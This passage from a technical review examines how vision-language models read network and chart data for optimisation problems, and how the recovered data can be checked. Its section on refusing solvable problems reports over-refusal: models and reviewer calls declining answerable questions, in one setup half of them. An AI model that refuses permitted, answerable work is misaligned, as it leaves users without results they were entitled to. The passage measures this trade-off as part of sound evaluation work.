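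They conclude that models decline to answer when the gap is explicit and otherwise try to answer from the remaining data. This explanation fits the results, but the masked and cropped group has only 80 questions. It also suggests that models would easily miss one blank capacity among twenty legible ones, although none of these questions tests that case.

More recent models still have trouble noticing when something is missing. In *MissingBench-Verified*, Luo, Guo and colleagues (2026) edited 452 photographs to remove one essential part of an object, such as a bicycle's handlebar. They asked nine models from 2026 whether the part was clearly visible, hard to see or not visible.

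| Model | Noticed the missing part (%) | Right on the original photograph (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 70.1 | 97.1 |
| Qwen3.8 Omni Flash | 60.4 | 96.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 54.2 | 98.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.0 | 94.2 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 46.9 | 99.8 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 42.7 | 99.1 |

The other three models scored between 39.6% and 46.2% on the edited photographs. People noticed the missing part 97.6% of the time, but that figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers re-edited any photograph that misled most of their reviewers.

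The models even had an advantage, because the question named the missing part. Every model improved when Luo and colleagues added a report that detection software hadn't found the part. The report helped most when it came after the model's first answer, but even then 44% to 85% of the original errors remained.

These are photographs of familiar objects, and a model may report a handlebar because bicycles nearly always have one. Similarly, it may fill in a blank label in a network diagram because arrows there usually have labels. But it would have to make up a particular number, which it might be less likely to do. A test on real diagrams would settle the question.

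*Can Large Multimodal Models Actively Recognize Faulty Inputs?* (2025) comes closer to the blank-label case by deleting one fact from a problem. One example gives a rectangle's length as 3 cm and the ratio of length to width as 3:2, so its area is 6 cm². Without the length, the area cannot be determined. The rules for making these problems require that the image not reveal the deleted fact.

The same method would suit optimisation problems, because a solver can be used to check whether the deleted number affects the optimum. A test could blank one value in an MM-OptBench figure and solve the problem across that value's plausible range. The model should be able to answer if the optimum stays the same, and should otherwise give a range or ask for the missing value.

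### Refusing solvable problems

A model that always declined would get a perfect score on unanswerable problems, so a test has to include solvable ones too. In Croteau and Heffernan's test, Grok 4 had the highest refusal rate when the figure was missing, but it also refused 31.7% of the time when the figure was present. When it answered, it was right about as often as the better models, so its low overall score comes largely from those refusals.

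Madhusudhan and colleagues measured how refusals change with different instructions and with a second model call, which reviews the answer and can replace it with "I don't know". The table covers their science and engineering questions. The middle column of figures is calculated from the published totals.

| Model and method | Declined unanswerable questions (%) | Declined answerable questions (%) | Right on answerable questions (%) |
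|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, ordinary prompt | 1.2 | 0 | 60.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, strong instruction to decline | 41.7 | 5 | 59.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, ordinary prompt with reviewer | 82.9 | 50 | 38.2 |
| GPT-5, ordinary prompt | 4.9 | 1 | 68.3 |
| GPT-5, strong instruction to decline | 37.2 | 11 | 61.8 |
| GPT-5, ordinary prompt with reviewer | 61.7 | 22 | 53.6 |

The strong instruction is worth using with Claude, because it caught about 40% more of the unanswerable questions and lowered accuracy on the others by only one point. The reviewer caught twice as many again but rejected half of the questions that had an answer. Sending half of all usable diagrams back to a planner would remove much of the benefit of automatic extraction, though it might be worthwhile if a wrong plan could damage equipment.

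Training a model to decline involves a similar trade-off. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), a model trained on blank images learned to decline them but still answered when the image was unrelated to the question. Adding unrelated images to the training data largely fixed this but raised false refusals by 22 percentage points. A model trained to decline blank pages may therefore still accept a diagram with one missing label, and training it on missing labels could make it flag complete diagrams as incomplete.

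In data extraction, a model can return a partial result instead of either answering or refusing the whole problem. For the four-node diagram, it can return the three capacities it can read, mark the B→D capacity as missing, and keep the formulation intact with $c$ in place of the number, so that a planner has only one value to look up.

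## Checking a recovered specification

A misread capacity is harder to spot than a missing one because it looks like any other entry instead of leaving a gap. The table shows three reading errors in the four-node network. In each case the program runs and returns a result without any warning.

| Recovered data | Reported maximum flow | What happens in the real network |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | 7 | The plan works and is optimal |
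| C→D read as 5, not 6 | 7 | The plan works and is optimal |
| B→D read as 8, not 3 | 9 | The plan sends 5 units along an arrow that carries 3 |
| C→D left out | 3 | The plan works but sends 4 units too few |

The C→D misreading would pass any test that looks only at the answer. The solver can't detect the other two errors either. For this network, the maximum flow is

$$F = \min(c_{AB}, c_{BD}) + \min(c_{AC}, c_{CD}),$$

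where each $c$ is a capacity, and any non-negative capacities make a valid problem. Sending nothing always satisfies the constraints, so a misread capacity can't even make the problem infeasible. With an 8 in place of the 3, the solver finds the correct answer for a different network. Detecting the mistake takes a comparison with the image, and it is easiest to make before any solving starts.

### A data record and automatic tests

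The model should first return the instance data as a structured record, with no formulation or code. For the four-node network, the record should have one line per arrow, giving its start, end, capacity and unit. The extraction prompt that Li and colleagues used to diagnose failures on MM-OptBench is a good template. It includes an instruction not to solve the problem, and it has fields for assumptions and for anything uncertain or missing. Some replies were unusable, but such failures are obvious and a program can repeat the request.

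The solver program should load this record instead of containing its own copy of the numbers. Otherwise someone could check the record and then run a program with different data.

Ordinary software can test the record almost instantly and at no real cost:

- Types and units: every capacity is a non-negative number, in the same unit as the others.
- Ranges: no value is ten times larger than its neighbours, which might mean a lost decimal point.
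- Totals: the entries add up to any total printed in the figure.
- Symmetry: straight-line distances are the same in both directions.
- Connections: every point except the destination has a way out.

The connection test detects the missing C→D edge because flow can enter C but not leave it. Real networks have dead ends too, so this is a reason to look again, not proof of an error. The 5 and the 8 pass every test on the list.

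Each test also has to suit the problem. *Fix What's Wrong, Keep What's Right* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that made a table of bandwidths symmetrical, although the links' bandwidths differed by direction. The best route didn't use any of the altered links, so the program still returned the right answer, 84. A symmetry test would have passed the altered table and rejected the original.

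### A second reading

The next step is to read the image again in a new query that doesn't include the first record, and compare the two results entry by entry. Suppose two readers each get 1% of entries wrong. If their errors are independent, they both misread a given entry with probability $0.01^2 = 0.0001$, so the chance of at least one shared error in a 60-entry table is about 0.6%. If they share half their errors, the chance rises to $1 - 0.995^{60} \approx 26\%$. The value of a second reading therefore depends mostly on how different the readers are.

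*ORCHID* (2026), which collects thermodynamic data from publications, compares two vision-language models' readings of the page image with the PDF's stored text, where there is any. Stored text is a particularly useful check because it doesn't depend on vision. The project found that it had mistakenly counted empty readings as votes, so some rows that seemed to be supported by two readings were supported by only one. In the four-node example, an empty reading for C→D doesn't confirm that the arrow is absent.

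The comparison should check the list of entries before their values. In *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026), models from 2026 extracted results from tables in ten papers. The models generally extracted the same numbers and differed mainly in which rows they included.

Reading a chart many times with one model is a weaker check. Berkane and colleagues took up to 20 readings of each chart and measured how much the values varied. Charts whose readings varied more tended to be read less accurately, but the rank correlation was only about −0.3 to −0.4. The extra readings multiplied the cost by roughly 4 to 16, though the sums were small. For Qwen3-VL, reading 1,000 dense charts cost $9.03 instead of $0.63.

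This check cannot detect consistent misreadings. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Consistency Has a Computable Blind Spot*, redrew charts in eight visual styles without changing the data. On 97 of 900 questions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave largely the same answer across the styles and was wrong.

Cropping gives the same model a different view, but each crop requires another query. In *InSight-doc* (2026), the model first sees reduced page images and can request an enlarged crop of any region. For a dense diagram, a crop taken from the original file can restore digits that scaling had blurred. Cropping may also help by removing the background. *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?* (2026) cites a study in which hiding the background raised accuracy at the same resolution, while enlarging the whole image did not. But crops can cause new errors. According to *Know When to Zoom* (2026), earlier work found that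 small changes in image size, which alter how software divides the image into tiles, can turn right answers into wrong ones. It is safer to compare the crop's reading with the first than to replace the first with it.

### Redrawing the figure

Two readers can agree on a wrong value, so checking the record also requires comparing it with the image. Software can redraw the network from the record, with the points in their original positions, and show it beside the source. A person can then spot errors such as an 8 in place of a 3 or a missing arrow.

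Asking the model to read the redrawn figure is not a substitute. If the model misread a 3 in the original as an 8, the redrawn figure will contain an 8. The model will probably read that 8 correctly, so the two readings will match despite the error.

*ChartRevive* (2026) describes an interface for this kind of review. It places the extracted points over the original chart, and the user can drag a point to its correct position to update the value in the table. Another view shows the original in green, the reconstruction in red and the overlap in grey. This makes a misplaced mark easy to see, but most reviewers will still miss a one-pixel error in a bar. The check mainly requires the reviewer's time, which grows with the number of marks.

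A model can do part of the comparison. In *ChartLens* (2026), Gemini 3.5 Flash receives the chart and the extracted table together, checks the table's structure, completeness and values, and edits only the entries it flags as wrong. This takes about one more query, but the checking model may have the same weaknesses as the model that extracted the table.

Khanbayov and Kurban propose a stricter test, in which the tester changes the data by a known amount, redraws the figure in the same style, and checks whether the model's answer changes by the matching amount. Suppose a model reads every bar 20% too high, so it reports a bar of 200 as 240. If the tester doubles the data, the model reports 480, which is twice its first answer, so the test misses the error. If the tester adds 200 instead, the model again reports 480, but its first answer implies 440, so the test catches the error. A model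 that reads every bar 50 too high would first report 250. Adding 200 would miss this error, but doubling would catch it, because the model would report 450 instead of 500. If a model reports $\alpha a + \beta$ for a true value $a$, multiplying the data by $c$ leaves a discrepancy of $\beta(1-c)$ and adding $\delta$ leaves $\delta(\alpha-1)$, so the two edits together expose every error of this form.

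On the 97 stable errors, Khanbayov and Kurban caught 53.6% this way, with false alarms on 14% of correct answers. At the same false-alarm rate, comparing repeated answers caught 23.1% of the errors in a smaller sample. The test needs up to three edited figures per question. It did much worse when a model confused labels, catching 29.8% of such errors in a hand-checked sample, compared with 92.1% of errors in scale or offset.

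Rotating all the labels instead of swapping two of them raised detection from 5.3% to 44.0% on 150 charts with six categories. Khanbayov and Kurban present this eightfold gain as a match for their theory, under which a swap misses 48 of the 720 possible label arrangements and a rotation misses 6. But an eightfold drop in errors missed doesn't imply an eightfold rise in errors caught.

The edits require the figure's data, which a planner with only a screenshot doesn't have. The method is better suited to testing a model in advance on a dashboard template that the organisation's software can redraw.

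### Checking the formulation and code

Once the record matches the image, we still need to check that the program uses it correctly. The simplest approach is to ask the model to review its own work. Li and colleagues gave three models one chance to revise each failed answer on MM-OptBench, either without feedback or with feedback from running the code. The feedback included error messages, timeouts and returned output, but not the correct answer. The table shows the percentage of all 780 problems solved.

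| Stage | GLM-4.5V | Qwen-VL-Max | Qwen3-VL-Plus | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 13.1 | 15.6 | 18.1 | 15.6 |
| After self-review | 15.5 | 17.6 | 21.9 | 18.3 |
| After feedback from running the code | 16.8 | 17.7 | 22.9 | 19.1 |

Self-review repaired only about 3% of the failures, and solver feedback about 4%. Solver feedback helps when a program crashes, but a program with a misread capacity still runs and returns an ordinary number. The gains would probably be even smaller in practice, because the researchers used the answer key to select the failed answers. A planner would have to request a revision of every program, including the correct ones. When Wu and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol to check and repair its own answers to text problems with a single prompt, it fixed 7.9% of the wrong answers but spoiled 6.6% of the right ones, so accuracy rose only from 51.2% to 51.7%.

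More structured systems do better. *OptArgus* compares a problem description with the formulation and code. A coordinating model divides the check among specialist models for the objective, variables, constraints and code, and their findings are merged into a short report. On 484 correct examples, the system raised no false alarm in 85.3% of cases, compared with 48.3% for a single model doing the same job. On 1,266 examples with one planted error, its first finding gave the right broad category 76.7% of the time but the exact type only 40.3% of the time, so a reviewer would often have only a rough indication of where the error lies.

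Wu and colleagues' system, OPT-Kraken, also makes repairs. It extracts the requirements and data from the problem text and keeps only the items for which it can find supporting words there. It then compares these with the formulation and code, and restricts most repairs to the parts that an error affects. It accepts a new version only if the code runs and passes a separate audit. On 801 programs by DeepSeek V4 Flash, it raised accuracy from 44.8% to 64.9%, fixing 163 of the 442 wrong programs and breaking 2 of the 359 correct ones. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it raised accuracy from 51.2% to 65.7% and broke no correct programs. The process took an average of 3.65 model calls, 34,000 tokens and 16 seconds per problem, compared with about 2,200 tokens and 9 seconds for writing the original formulation and program.

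The two projects differ on how often a correct answer comes from a faulty program. *OptArgus* reports rates of up to 31.1% for some of its 13 models, while Wu and colleagues found only 4 cases among 359 correct answers. The 31.1% rate isn't typical, because it comes from the worst model in a group that included systems trained specially for optimisation. Wu and colleagues' count covers a single model.

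Neither system checks images. If given the extracted record as part of the problem text, they could find a missing balance constraint or a capacity attached to the wrong variable. But if the record contains a misread value, such as 8 for B→D, they will treat it as correct and approve a program that uses it.

### Choosing which values to check by hand

A person may not have time to compare all 228 facts in a large network with the drawing. Sensitivity analysis, which measures how the optimum changes when one number changes, can show which facts to check first. For the four-node network with the correct record, it gives the following results.

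| Arrow | Recorded capacity | True capacities that leave the optimum at 7 |
|---|---|---|
| A→B | 5 | 3 or more |
| A→C | 4 | Only 4 |
| B→D | 3 | Only 3 |
| C→D | 6 | 4 or more |

A reviewer who has time to check only two values should check A→C and B→D, because any error in either changes the answer. The answer would stay the same even if C→D were off by 2.

However, the analysis starts from the recovered data, which may be wrong. If the capacity of B→D is misread as 8, the reported flow of 9 uses only 5 of those units. Small changes to the 8 have no effect, so a standard sensitivity report would rank the wrong number among the least important. A better method is to solve the problem again with each plausible substitution, such as 3 for 8 or 1 for 7. Replacing the 8 with 3 lowers the optimum from 9 to 7, so B→D should be checked. Any value on which two readings disagree should also be tested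 this way.

Testing three alternatives for each of 228 facts, one change at a time, takes 684 solver runs. The reference solvers for MM-OptBench's network problems took a median of 0.021 seconds, so the whole test would take about 15 seconds. The slowest 5% of scheduling problems took about 37 seconds or more each, so hundreds of runs on one of those would take hours. Changing one value at a time can also miss errors that matter only in combination, and it can't find an arrow missing from the record.

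Checking the solution against the original figure covers some of these gaps. For a maximum-flow problem, the solver can supply a plan and a cut, a set of arrows whose removal leaves no route from start to finish. A reviewer needs to confirm two things on the drawing:

1. Every arrow in the plan exists and can carry the flow assigned to it.
2. The cut really blocks every route, and its capacities add up to the reported flow.

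If both are true, the reported flow is the real optimum, even if other entries in the record are wrong. With B→D recorded as 8, the plan fails because it sends 5 units along an arrow marked 3. With C→D missing, the plan works, but the cut fails because it consists only of B→D and the drawing still shows a route through C. With C→D recorded as 5, both checks correctly pass because the plan is optimal.

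Linear programs in general have a similar proof of optimality, called a dual solution. Scheduling and other problems with yes-or-no choices usually have no proof short enough to check by hand. A reviewer can still confirm that a schedule satisfies the constraints shown in the figure, but usually can't confirm that it is the best possible schedule.

### Asking for the data file

Requesting the original data takes a message and perhaps some waiting, which is often less trouble than careful checking. It makes most sense when two readings still differ after a close look, when the plan depends on a difference smaller than the figure can show, or when filters or hidden values may affect the data. It also makes sense if the organisation will solve the same problem every week, since a direct connection to the data removes the need to read the figure.

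If no spreadsheet is available, a vector file is the next best choice because it stores shapes as coordinates instead of pixels. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) describes software that reads those coordinates directly, redraws the recovered data with the same plotting library, and compares the parts of the original and redrawn files that carry data. Converting the PDF to another vector format first, a common shortcut, loses much of the precision.

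A data file can also be wrong. It may cover a different week from the dashboard or omit a restriction that the original showed only by shading. Comparing the file's date, any filters and a few of its values with the image will catch most of these mismatches.
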